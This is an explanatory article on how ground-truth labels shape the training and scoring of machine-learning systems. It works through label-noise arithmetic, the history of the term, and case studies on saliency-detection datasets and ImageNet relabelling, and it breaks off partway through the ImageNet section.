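# How ground-truth datasets define what a machine-learning system is taught to treat as correct

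## What a ground-truth dataset is and how it trains and scores a system

In machine learning, software works out a program's rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Ground truth is the set of answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test such a program. A ground-truth dataset stores those answers with the material they belong to, such as photographs with the names of the things in them or hospital scans with a diagnosis. The answers are called "truth" by convention. They come from people, instruments or old records, and some are wrong, but training and scoring work the same way regardless.

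### Inputs, labels, loss and score

To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects 1,000 emails, the inputs, and pays people, called annotators, to give each one a label of 1 for spam or 0 for not spam. The developer then shuffles the emails and puts 800 in a training set and 200 in a test set, which the developer sets aside for later.

During training, the filter estimates the probability that each of the 800 emails is spam, as a number between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss turns the distance between that number and the email's label into a penalty. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the labelled answer. If the filter outputs 0.9 for an email labelled spam, the penalty is −ln(0.9), about 0.11. If the annotator had labelled the same email "not spam", the penalty would be −ln(0.1), about 2.30, more than twenty times as large.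 The training software repeatedly adjusts the filter's internal settings to reduce the total penalty, which is calculated from the labels whether or not they are correct.

Then the developer unlocks the 200 test emails, runs the finished filter on them and counts how often its answers match the labels. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) defines testing as measuring the agreement between predicted and correct labels. As Su points out, this definition assumes that somebody knows the correct labels, but in practice often nobody does.

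Developers keep the test emails out of training because a filter could score perfectly on the training emails by storing them. The University of Cambridge course page *Dataset splitting* notes that a developer who expected to meet only emails already in the training data might as well use a lookup table. Many developers also keep a third portion, the development or validation set, for choosing between versions of a system before the final test. Separating training data from test data is about as old as machine learning. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the field's first benchmark, a shared dataset on which researchers compare different systems, to 1,800 letters and digits that Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky scanned at Bell Labs in 1959. Bledsoe, a researcher at Sandia Labs, obtained the punch cards and used 40 of the writers for training and 10 for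 testing, possibly the first split of this kind. When other researchers later asked people to read the characters, their answers differed from the labels on 15.7% of them, or about one in six, and each difference was counted as the reader's error.

The same annotators, working to the same instructions, produce the 800 training labels and the 200 test labels, so their decisions serve as both the target in training and the standard for scoring. This double use is the central observation of Jaton's *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (2017), a sociological study of an image-processing laboratory. If the annotators label every shop newsletter as spam, the filter will learn to block newsletters, and its test score will go up for doing so. Brodley and Friedl's *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* gives the same warning in general form, that when one mechanism labels all the data, high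 accuracy on a supposedly independent test set may only mean that the method has fitted that mechanism's systematic errors.

### Precision and recall

A system's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the labels. Accuracy is misleading when one of the answers is rare. If 3 emails in 100 are spam, a filter that never flags anything is 97% accurate but catches no spam. Researchers therefore usually report precision and recall as well. Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled as targets, and recall is the share of labelled targets that the system flagged.

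- Precision = hits / (hits + false alarms)
- Recall = hits / (hits + misses)

In an example diagrammed in Jaton's study, a detection program finds 30 targets, misses 18 and flags 12 things that are not targets. Its precision is 30/42, or 0.71, and its recall is 30/48, or 0.625 (the diagram gives 0.62). Jaton's text describes recall as "the fraction of targets among the detected items", which, read literally, is the definition of precision, but the diagram's numbers follow the standard definition of recall. Improving one measure usually worsens the other, because a program that flags more items catches more targets but also raises more false alarms.

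All of these counts rely on the labels being correct. Suppose 4 of the 12 false alarms were real targets that the annotators overlooked. Then the program actually made 34 hits and 8 false alarms, so its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.65, both higher than the published figures.

### What wrong labels do to a score

With two possible labels the effect is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the share of cases on which the system is really right, and *e* the share of test labels that are wrong, and suppose the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the annotators'. The system matches the label when both are right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also matches when both are wrong, because with only two answers available two wrong answers are the same answer. That adds (1 − *a*)*e*:

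measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

With 5% of the labels wrong, three different systems come out as follows.

| System | Really right | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Makes mistakes unrelated to the annotators' | 90% | 86% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Repeats every one of the annotators' mistakes | 95% | 100% |

If the mistakes really are unrelated, the damage is tolerable. Anyone who knows *e* can recover the true accuracy by subtracting *e* from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − 2*e*, which turns 86% back into 90%. The better system still scores higher, although the gap between any two systems shrinks by a tenth. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of classes. The proof assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true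 class, and that the right label remains the most likely one for each class. Under those assumptions, the highest accuracy any system can expect on fresh labels is 1 minus the error rate, and only a system that is always right reaches it.

This breaks down in the third row of the table. A system that is wrong on one case in twenty scores higher than a system that is never wrong, because its errors are the same as the annotators'. This can happen if the annotators' mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn in training, as with the newsletters, or if the test answers have leaked into the training data. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and looked for questions on which stronger models agreed *less* with the official answer than weaker ones did, a good sign that the official answer is wrong. One reward model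 (a model that grades other models' answers) agreed with the wrong official answers on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable models. Land and Bikel think leaked data or excessive tuning to the benchmark could explain this, but say the responses alone are not enough to tell which.

In *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, Foody (2024) simulated both kinds of error for maps made from satellite images, using a classifier that is right 85% of the time. Errors shared between the classifier and the labels raised its scores, while independent errors generally lowered them. The distortion is greatest for rare classes. If 100 of 10,000 pixels are water and 95% of the labels are right for each class, the labels mark 95 real water pixels and 495 dry pixels as water. The classifier identifies about 81 of those water pixels and 74 of those dry pixels as water,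 so its measured recall is 155/590, or 26%, although its true recall is 85%.

Label errors also matter more as systems improve. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from user feedback contained more errors than the best spam filters made, even when those filters were trained on user feedback. Suppose a filter errs on 0.5% of emails and the labels are wrong on 2%. The measured error is then about 2.5%, mostly because of wrong labels. Language models have now reached this point on many tests. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites a practical ceiling of about 96% on one widely used Arabic exam benchmark because some of the official answers are incorrect.

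The clearest recent case concerns word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The best published scores on the standard test had stayed at roughly 79–83% for years. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) started from a version of the test that others had already corrected once. They had three lexicographers review the items that a panel of models flagged, changed 211 more labels and removed 56 items as unanswerable. The best models now score around 95% on the revised test. Better models account for part of that rise, but the team also corrected the labels in a *training* corpus and retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. All three gained several points on test sets that the team had not relabelled. Errors in the old labels had therefore made systems less accurate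 as well as lowering their measured scores. On the hardest items, agreement among the lexicographers was only 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which suggests that some items had no single right answer rather than a wrong label.

Random label errors do less harm in training data than in test data. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with eight points in two classes, where each label has a one-in-four chance of being flipped. A system given one example of each point can match every label, including the wrong ones, but is then right on only 75% of the points. With 32 examples, the points repeat with conflicting labels. No rule can match more than 75% of those labels, and the rule that matches 75% is right on every point, so the better system has the lower training score. Errors that follow a pattern do not cancel out in this way. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision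 encoder need* (2026) estimates that random errors in 3.5% of labels would lower a small classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points, while the same number of errors between easily confused options would lower it by 1.3 points.

### From the ground to the dataset

Using this arithmetic assumes that a true answer exists and that somebody could, in principle, check it. The term "ground truth" comes from a field where such checks were possible. *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term* (Woodhouse, 2021) reports that the phrase appears in an English poem of 1833, meaning a fundamental truth, but that its technical use seems to have begun with military reconnaissance. Papers from early 1964 in the CIA's archive use it for the actual conditions beneath an aircraft's sensors, and one includes a request for weather reports, flash photographs and airport logs as well as a description of the target.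 By 1965 the term had appeared in print in civilian remote sensing, the study of the earth from aircraft and satellites.

From there the term moved into computing in small steps. Tollmann (2024), in *Ground Truthing in Digital Technoculture*, describes a 1978 NASA paper on classifying satellite data by computer, which recommended training the classifier on at least three sample sites on the ground for each type of land cover. In 1977, in the first use of this kind that the Oxford English Dictionary records, the ground truth was an original image rather than a site on the ground. Woodhouse counts some 22,000 articles in computer science and engineering that use the term, several times the number in remote sensing.

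As early as 1972, Roger Hoffer wrote in a NASA report that the term "ground truth" had fallen into disfavour, partly because fieldwork mistakes had sometimes made the "truth" false. He proposed "surface observations" instead. Woodhouse would accept the term for a few uses such as crop mapping, where a person can walk into the field and see what grows there. For other uses, he considers it a colloquialism for what measurement standards call an accepted reference value.

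Most machine-learning labels are best described as "accepted" because people have to choose the categories before anyone can check the labels. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) give an example from Mars in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it reached 74% accuracy. When they assigned the same pixels to 5 broader types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. Neither set of categories contained a mistake, and which one is better depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need the finer distinctions.

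### The bias that learning requires

Even correct labels would not be enough to determine what a system learns. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell showed why in a 1980 paper. To illustrate, suppose a spam filter describes emails by three yes-or-no features: whether they contain a link, whether the sender is unknown, and whether they mention money. There are then eight possible kinds of email. If the training set covers five of them, all correctly labelled, eight different rules fit the examples perfectly, one for each way of labelling the three missing kinds. For any missing kind, four of the rules give "spam" and four give "not spam", so a learner with no preference among the rules can classify only the kinds of email in its training set.

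To go beyond the examples it has seen, the learner needs a reason to favour one rule over another, such as a preference for rules that use few features. Mitchell called this bias, and it is now usually called inductive bias. Gordon and desJardins quote the definition: "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from whether it fits the examples already seen.

Social bias, by contrast, means that a system's outputs systematically and unjustifiably disadvantage a group of people. A spam filter has a social bias if it blocks legitimate emails from non-native English speakers more often than those from other people. The bias may come from the annotators' habits or from too few such emails in the training set. It may also come from an inductive bias, since a preference for simple rules can favour a rule that works for most writers but fails a minority. Even then, the remedy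 is a different inductive bias, because every learning system must have one.

Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, extends Mitchell's argument by treating ground-truth datasets themselves as necessary biases, and concludes that a "bias-free ML algorithm is an oxymoron". This stretches Mitchell's definition, in which bias is what a learner uses *beyond* consistency with the examples, because the labels are part of the examples. Two developers can run the same learner, with the same inductive bias, on differently labelled emails and get two different filters. Jaton is right that both filters depend on choices from outside the algorithm. But the fact that learning needs some bias doesn't justify any particular label or make an unfair one acceptable.

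### Whether unsupervised methods escape

The systems described so far all learn from labels, an approach developers call supervised learning. Unsupervised methods look for patterns in the inputs alone, for example by grouping similar emails. Many researchers hope these methods will remove the need for costly labels and the influence of labelers' habits.

Jaton argues that unsupervised methods do without ground truths only in theory. He looked at four award-winning papers from 2019 that introduced unsupervised image-processing methods, and all four used human-labelled benchmarks to show that their methods worked. He also cites Anja Bechmann and Geoffrey Bowker, who documented how they used an unsupervised program to find topics in Facebook data. They had to choose the number of topics, clean the data with some idea of what a meaningful group would look like, and interpret the groups by hand.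 Jaton therefore prefers the term "ground-truthing" for the work of defining a problem, assembling data and deciding what counts as a correct result, which can happen even where no labelled dataset exists.

Four papers from one area of the field, which Jaton admits to having picked rather arbitrarily, are thin evidence for a general claim, though few researchers would deny that they test unsupervised methods on labelled benchmarks. The scope of the claim is a larger problem. Jaton concedes that the learning function doesn't need labels. If all the labels in a dataset were swapped for different ones, a supervised filter would become a different filter when retrained, while an unsupervised program would produce the same groups as before and only get a different score. The labels can still affect which unsupervised program is used, if its developers try twenty versions and keep the one that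 scores best, but people make that selection after the learning is done. And if "ground-truthing" includes any judgement that a result makes sense, the claim is true of every tool that anyone has ever checked, which makes it less informative about machine learning.

Most of a language model's training is self-supervised. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the loss compares the prediction with the word that actually came next. That word serves as the label even though no annotator supplied it, so whoever selects the texts also selects the targets. In "Ground Truths Are Human Constructions", a short essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jaton writes that self-supervised learning uses output targets only for evaluation. This is true of targets that annotators write, but the next word is also a target, and it is used in training. He adds that most commercial generative systems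 combine self-supervised parts with supervised ones. In the supervised parts, the annotators' labels enter the loss just as they do in the spam filter.

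## Salient objects: a laboratory builds the answers before the algorithm

Saliency detection means finding the parts of a picture that draw the eye, and it could help crop photographs automatically or fit them onto small screens. People who label spam roughly agree on what spam is, but computer scientists working on saliency had no such agreement, because different people notice different things in the same picture. When Laurent Itti and two colleagues tried an early saliency program on ordinary photographs in 1998, they wrote that "no objective reference is available for comparison". According to Jaton, whose 2017 laboratory study includes a history of the field, researchers could evaluate such programs only on artificial images like those in psychology experiments, such as a set of dots interrupted by a vertical dash.

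### From many opinions to one object

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Detect A Salient Object*, supplied the missing reference. They accepted that people may disagree about what is salient, and decided to settle the matter by a vote, and only for pictures with a single salient object. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 130,099 high-quality pictures, mostly from image forums and search engines.
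2. They picked out by hand more than 60,000 that contained a salient object or a distinctive foreground object.
3. They cut these to 20,840, leaving out any picture whose salient object was very large.
4. Three people each drew a rectangle around the most salient object in all 20,840 pictures, taking 10 to 20 seconds over each.
5. They took 5,000 pictures at random from those on which the three rectangles agreed closely, and nine other people drew rectangles on these.

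The laboratory left out very large objects because they make the test too easy. If an object fills 80% of a picture, a program that selects the whole picture gets 80% precision and 100% recall without detecting the object.

"Agreed closely" had an exact meaning. Let *n*₃ be the number of pixels inside all three rectangles, *n*₂ the number inside exactly two, and *n*₁ the number inside only one. A picture qualified if the following score was above 0.8:

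agreement = 3*n*₃ / (3*n*₃ + 2*n*₂ + *n*₁)

The rule is more lenient than Jaton's description of it as 80% of pixels in common, because it counts each pixel once for every rectangle that covers it. If 800 pixels are inside all three rectangles, 100 are inside two and 200 are inside only one, the score is 2,400/2,800, or 0.86. But the three people agree on only 800 of the 1,100 pixels that any of them marked, or 73%.

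All three people agreed closely on 63% of the pictures. The other 37%, about 7,700 pictures, were ineligible for the set of 5,000. Liu and colleagues print a few examples of disagreement. Some show several separate objects, and in one the object has parts that are themselves interesting.

A later experiment gives an idea of how much disagreement the selection removed. In *What is a salient object?*, Borji (2014) had 70 students outline the object that stood out most in each of 120 photographs, which came from an eye-tracking study and had not been picked as clear examples. Two students' outlines overlapped by 0.37 on average, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines). This figure can't be compared directly with Liu's, because the scales differ and hand-drawn outlines match less easily than boxes. Still, the students disagreed most on scenes with several foreground objects,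 which also tended to fail Liu's test.

This process replaced the question "What attracts attention in this picture?", which can have several answers or none, with "Which one object would nearly everybody put a box around?" The new question has a single answer for each of the 5,000 pictures because Liu and colleagues kept only pictures for which it did. They were open about this, and named pictures with several salient objects, or none, as future work. They also kept the disputed pictures in their larger set, trained partly on it and reported results for both sets, which Jaton's summary leaves out. Their program beat two older ones on both sets, but by more on the filtered pictures, where its overall error was 49% and 38% lower than theirs, compared with 42% and 34% lower on the larger set.

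One of the two losing programs was Itti's, which predicts a few points where the eye will land. To score it, Liu and colleagues drew a rectangle around 95% of its points. So the field's first large comparison on natural photographs judged Itti's program on a task it wasn't designed for.

### Boxes and outlines

Liu and colleagues published their pictures and labels, and other laboratories began to compete on them. Jaton recounts that Wang and Li (2008), in *A two-stage approach to saliency detection in images*, accepted the single-object question but objected to the boxes. Suppose a bird fills half of a 10,000-pixel box. One program traces the bird exactly. Another marks 8,000 pixels inside the box, covering the bird and 3,000 pixels of sky.

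| | Scored against the box | Scored against the bird's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tracing | precision 100%, recall 50% | precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Blob | precision 100%, recall 80% | precision 62.5%, recall 100% |

The worse program scores higher against the box labels. Wang and Li therefore traced the objects by hand in 300 of Liu's pictures, and the order reverses when the programs are scored against these outlines. A researcher could also fix the comparison by drawing a box around each program's output before scoring it, as Liu and colleagues did with their own, but then a program would get no credit for a good outline.

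The outlines made the answers more precise but did not change how the problem was defined. By 2013 laboratories had published several more datasets, some with two objects in a picture or with objects away from the centre, but Jaton found that they still treated saliency as a matter of separating objects from background. Borji, a researcher in the field, made much the same complaint, writing that current datasets "have shaped a definition for this problem". He also showed that some of these datasets were undemanding tests. As a control, he averaged all the human labels, which gave roughly a blob in the middle of the frame, and submitted that blob as the answer for every picture. On 5,000 outlined pictures derived from Liu's collection, it scored higher than three of seven published programs.

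### The Group's new answers

From November 2013 to June 2014, Jaton followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, whom he calls the Group, at a European technical institute. They thought the pictures in existing datasets were too simple and contained too few faces, although faces attract attention immediately. They wanted a program that could find several objects and faces in a cluttered picture, outline them and rate their importance. No dataset contained such answers, so the Group had to make one before it could train or test anything.

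The Group collected 800 pictures, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and 632 of them included faces. Members discussed leaving out basketball photographs because workers might mark a player's face only because they recognised it. The Group then paid about $950 for 30 workers from a crowdsourcing company to draw rectangles around whatever they found salient. It didn't ask them for outlines because these would have been slow and expensive, and it expected careless work. One member also argued that people disagree about what is salient but hardly ever about where a tree ends. The Group therefore relied on the workers to identify the salient objects and drew the outlines itself.

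The Group spent most of another month turning the rectangles into answers. For each picture, it overlaid all the rectangles to make a weight map, in which a pixel's value rises with the number of rectangles covering it. It then used Otsu's method, a standard formula, to choose a threshold between high and low values, and kept the high-value regions. The members spent a week tracing the objects and faces inside these regions by hand. Each traced item received the average weight of its region, so if a face averaged 0.8 and a dog 0.4, the correct answer was that the face was twice as salient as the dog.

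*Modeling the Importance of Faces in Natural Images* (Jin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2015) describes a dataset with the same counts and labelling procedure. It is very probably the same dataset, though Jaton does not name the laboratory. In one picture, the workers' rectangles were so scattered that the official answer is blank, so a program that marks anything there is counted as wrong. Jin and colleagues infer that the picture has no particular salient region, but it may equally have several, each noticed by different workers. Liu and colleagues had excluded such pictures from their 5,000, whereas this dataset kept one and gave it a blank answer.

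The Group used 250 of the 800 pictures, chosen at random, to work out which numerical features were associated with high saliency, and based its program on those features. The program clearly outperformed the published programs on the remaining pictures.

### A rejection and a prize

The Group submitted a paper to a major European conference, and in June 2014 the three reviewers rejected it. They found the technical work sound but doubted the value of adding faces, and all three objected that the Group had tested its program only on its own ground truth. One suggested testing the program on additional ground truths and reporting separate results for pictures with and without faces.

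A member of the Group told Jaton that such tests made no sense, because most of the older datasets had no more than ten pictures with faces and "always" showed a bird or something similar in the centre. Jaton's blunter explanation is that the older programs would have won. That is likely, but nobody ran the comparison, even though the older datasets were free to download and the Group could have reused most of its code.

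A year later the Group submitted the same dataset and program to a smaller conference. The new paper presented the ground truth as the contribution and the program as an example of what it made possible, and it won the prize for best short paper. Jaton suggests that the Group's original mistake was to confuse a better score with a better question. The prize fits that reading, but the Group had changed both the argument and the conference, so the prize doesn't show which change mattered.

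### Whether the two kinds of program can be ranked

Jaton draws two views of algorithms from this episode. In what he calls the axiomatic view, an algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a given problem, and is judged by how well and how fast it does so. In the problem-oriented view, it is a set of instructions for retrieving answers that people designed beforehand, which raises the question of who designed them and how. Jaton considers both views legitimate. The problem-oriented view explains why the Group's program looks for faces at all, which examining its efficiency would not reveal. This view is what he means by "we get the algorithms of our ground truths".

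He makes the stronger claim that two algorithms built from ground truths with different targets are "irreducibly different and not commensurable". People can argue about which ground truth is better made or more useful, but they cannot call one algorithm more efficient than the other.

This would count against the Group as much as against its reviewers. If the Group's program can't be judged by its scores on the old pictures, then the old programs can't be judged by their scores on the new ones, so the chart in which the Group came first was not a ranking either.

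The claim also conflates two possible results. Suppose somebody tests an old program and a new one on both sets of pictures. If each does better on its own set, neither is better overall until a user says which pictures matter. A company that crops family photographs might choose the Group's program, and one that processes catalogue pictures might choose the other. But if one program does better on both sets, it is the better choice for either company. Only the tests the reviewers asked for can show which result is correct, so Jaton is wrong to say that these tests "would have produced no meaningful results".

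Both results occur in Borji's experiments. He built two new ground truths, Judd-A and Bruce-A. For Judd-A, two people outlined the objects in 900 pictures, and eye-tracking records determined which object counted as salient. Bruce-A consists of the 120 photographs that the 70 students outlined. The table gives seven published programs' scores on a measure that combines precision and recall, with ranks in brackets.

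| Program | Pictures derived from Liu's | Judd-A | Bruce-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBsal | 0.714 (1) | 0.406 (1) | 0.124 (7) |
| PCA | 0.664 (2) | 0.392 (2) | 0.245 (1) |
| Alexe | 0.610 (3) | 0.375 (3) | 0.138 (6) |
| SVO | 0.566 (4) | 0.354 (4) | 0.153 (5) |
| AWS | 0.541 (5) | 0.337 (5) | 0.224 (2) |
| HouNIPS | 0.532 (6) | 0.335 (6) | 0.167 (3) |
| FTS | 0.446 (7) | 0.245 (7) | 0.164 (4) |

Every program scores lower on the new pictures, but their order is the same on Judd-A as on Liu's pictures, even though eye movements had replaced people's stated choices as the basis for the correct answers. On Bruce-A, where the salient objects are very small, the order changes greatly. The leader comes last, and AWS and HouNIPS, which were designed to predict eye movements, rise to second and third. Jaton would expect this pattern. But PCA beats five of the six other programs on all three sets, so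 much of the ranking stays the same.

The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Borji also measured how reliably each program rates salient pixels above the rest. On that measure, PCA ranks first on Liu's pictures and on Bruce-A but sixth on Judd-A. Only FTS keeps the same rank throughout, in last place. Anyone claiming that one program is better than another therefore needs to name both the scoring rule and the ground truth.

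Jin and colleagues also retrained three of the eight competing programs on the new answers, and their own still performed best. They then added to three competing programs their model of how much a face matters, which is based on the face's size and the number of faces present. All three improved, and the lead became much smaller. Much of the original gap therefore came from that one component, which other laboratories could copy. The comparison is informative, but every figure in it comes from the new ground truth, and none shows how the program would have performed on older ground truths.

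Recent work on the related task of predicting where people look suggests that differences between ground truths can be measured. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) trained models on one of five eye-tracking datasets and tested them on the others. Performance fell by more than 40%, and training on four datasets still left 58% of that gap when the model was tested on the fifth. Adjusting fewer than 20 settings for each new dataset, such as how strongly viewers favour the centre of the picture and how widely their gaze scatters, closed 76% of the remaining gap, and 50 sample pictures were nearly enough to do it. However, all five datasets record the same kind of behaviour, and such small adjustments would not teach a program built around one central object to rate five faces by importance.

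Jaton's claim holds, then, when two ground truths require different outputs and each program performs best on its own ground truth. Högberg and colleagues, who take their definition of ground-truthing from him, have moved closer to the reviewers' position. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing a model's results on each. They accept that this costs more, and weigh the expense against the risk of overestimating how well a model works.

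### How far one project reaches

Jaton recorded the Group's meetings as they took place. The recordings show researchers deciding on the correct answers months before they had a program, for reasons that included a small budget and the limits of what crowd workers would do well. A published paper would normally include little of this. The project alone is enough to show that image-processing problems do not always arrive ready-made.

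The same recordings show that existing algorithms also helped shape the ground truth, which complicates Jaton's phrase about getting the algorithms of our ground truths. One member of the Group already had software for separating objects from their background, and another had a face detector. The Group planned to build on both, which is partly why it wanted faces and outlines in its answers. The ground truth did not determine the program either, since Jin and colleagues could train several quite different programs on one set of answers and get different results. Jaton qualifies the phrase with "to a certain extent".

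A single laboratory cannot show how common this is. Saliency is also a favourable case for Jaton's argument, because its targets are unusually vague. Jaton acknowledges that people who label cars or faces face only minor ambiguities, which leaves the makers of those ground truths less room to define the problem as they like. His later study, *Groundwork for AI* (2023), examines a very different field, through a benchmark for personalised cancer immunotherapy. Högberg and colleagues, citing that study, report that researchers kept using a ground truth of contested accuracy because it was the only one that worked for the task. Two cases studied by one sociologist are still weak evidence of how common this is, but they make it harder to dismiss the first as peculiar to images and vision.

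## ImageNet: crowd agreement on what a picture shows

The saliency researchers had only 800 pictures, so they could trace the objects in them by hand. ImageNet, a database that Li Fei-Fei and her colleagues started at Princeton University, has more than 14 million labelled pictures. No laboratory could go through so many, so the team paid strangers to vote on what each picture showed. Part of ImageNet became the best-known benchmark in computer vision. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that vision researchers still publish accuracy on it more often than any other figure.

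### Nouns, searches and votes

ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a tree, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) typed each group's synonyms into several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and collected over 10,000 candidate pictures per category on average. Only about one search result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to pick out the correct pictures.

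The team first tried using students. Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, recall calculating that the work would take 19 years without a break, based on 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures in each, three checks per picture and a speed of two pictures a second. The team also decided against letting algorithms do part of the labelling, because a machine-made dataset could only match the best algorithms of the time. They turned to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, where about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled pictures between 2007 and 2010.

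Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures, a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that showed an example of the category. The team encouraged workers to accept a picture even if it was cluttered or the object was partly hidden. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed depended on the category. At least ten people judged each picture in a first sample, and the team used their votes to calculate how reliable a smaller vote would be. Two yes votes with no dissent made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. An independent group later checked a sample of categories and found 99.7% of the labels correct.

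### What the question settled beforehand

In 2010 the team launched a yearly competition on 1,000 of the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version used since 2012, which has about 1.28 million pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The organisers keep the test labels secret, so most papers report accuracy on the validation pictures, and the audits examined those too.

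The workers had answered yes or no to questions such as "Does this picture contain a strawberry?", but systems in the competition had to choose which of 1,000 things was in the picture. A worker can be right that a picture contains a strawberry even when "strawberry" is a poor choice from the 1,000 options.

One difficulty is that some of the 1,000 categories overlap. The list has "tusker" as well as elephants, and "laptop" as well as "notebook computer". The organisers made sure that no category sat above another in WordNet's tree, which should have prevented overlaps, but the tree doesn't record them all. The list also has 120 breeds of dog, because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions.

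Each picture also has only one label, however many things it shows, because labelling everything in over a million pictures would have cost too much. The label is usually the term the team typed into the search engine. Russakovsky and colleagues describe a picture of a strawberry and an apple that is labelled only "strawberry". The competition therefore let a system give five answers for each picture and counted the response as correct if any matched the label.

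Finally, agreement is weaker evidence than it seems when everyone responds to the same suggested label. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Each label looks plausible until someone sees the better one, and adding voters doesn't help if they never see it. Checking finished labels has the same weakness. Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors in 1,500 test pictures, which again gives 99.7%, but a checker who starts from the label can easily miss a better one.

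### One picture with eight right answers

One validation picture has the original label "computer mouse". When Volkov and colleagues relabelled it, they accepted eight answers: computer mouse, computer keyboard, space bar, desk, mobile phone, sweatshirt, T-shirt and window shade. Four imaginary systems would score as follows.

| System | Its five answers, most confident first | Original label, first answer | Original label, any of five | New labels, first answer |
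|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | computer mouse, joystick, teapot, violin, banana | right | right | right |
| B | desk, computer keyboard, computer mouse, space bar, T-shirt | wrong | right | right |
| C | desk, computer keyboard, space bar, mobile phone, T-shirt | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | joystick, computer mouse, teapot, violin, banana | wrong | right | wrong |

System C fails both original tests even though all five things it names are in the picture. System D passes one of the tests with four wrong answers out of five.

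Beyer and colleagues introduced the new rule, which accepts a system's first answer if it matches any of the picture's labels. This makes crowded pictures easier, since a system only has to recognise the most obvious object. Volkov and colleagues therefore also cropped the pictures so that each crop contained a single labelled object, and their best system's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%.

If a picture shows eight things, a system that names one of them at random will match the original label one time in eight. Beyer and colleagues used this idea to test whether real systems had learned patterns in how the pictures were labelled. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a system that chose at random among the right answers would score about 30% on them. Two of the best real systems scored 71%, because they had learned to guess which of several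 right answers the original label would be. Part of this advantage could have a harmless explanation, since a system that names the most prominent object would also beat random choice if the label tended to be that object. But according to Volkov and colleagues, the label often isn't the most prominent object.

### Rebuilding the test by the original recipe

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested whether image classifiers would score as high on new pictures. They took pictures uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as the original workers. At least ten workers judged each picture. The researchers then chose 10,000 pictures on which workers agreed about as often as on the original validation pictures, and removed wrong labels by hand.

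Scores fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best system went from 83% to 72%. The order of the systems hardly changed, however, and a simple formula predicts the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A system that scores 70% on the old pictures should score 57.5% on the new ones, and one that scores 80% should score 68.6%, so a 10-point lead grows to 11.1 points. If years of competition had merely tuned systems to the old test pictures, the later systems' lead should have shrunk instead.

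Recht and colleagues also varied how much agreement they required. They made three test sets from the same pool of pictures and checked the labels in all of them.

| How they chose the pictures | Workers who accepted the label, on average | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement similar to the original pictures | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 points |

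The 14-point range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst neural networks of the previous six years. The level of agreement thus determines how hard the test is, even when every label is correct, and a score of 83% means little unless that level is known. Beyer and colleagues mention later work by Logan Engstrom and others that traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its pictures. If that is right, the drop is mostly due to the test itself.

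### Relabelling the old pictures

Recht and colleagues kept the original question, so their experiment couldn't reveal faults in it. Beyer and colleagues asked a different question about the original pictures. They had six systems suggest labels for every validation picture, and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five workers looked at each of the remaining 24,889 pictures with up to eight suggested labels side by side, and answered yes, no or maybe to each label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a similar change for 10,000 pictures, with annotators choosing a label for each object instead of confirming one.

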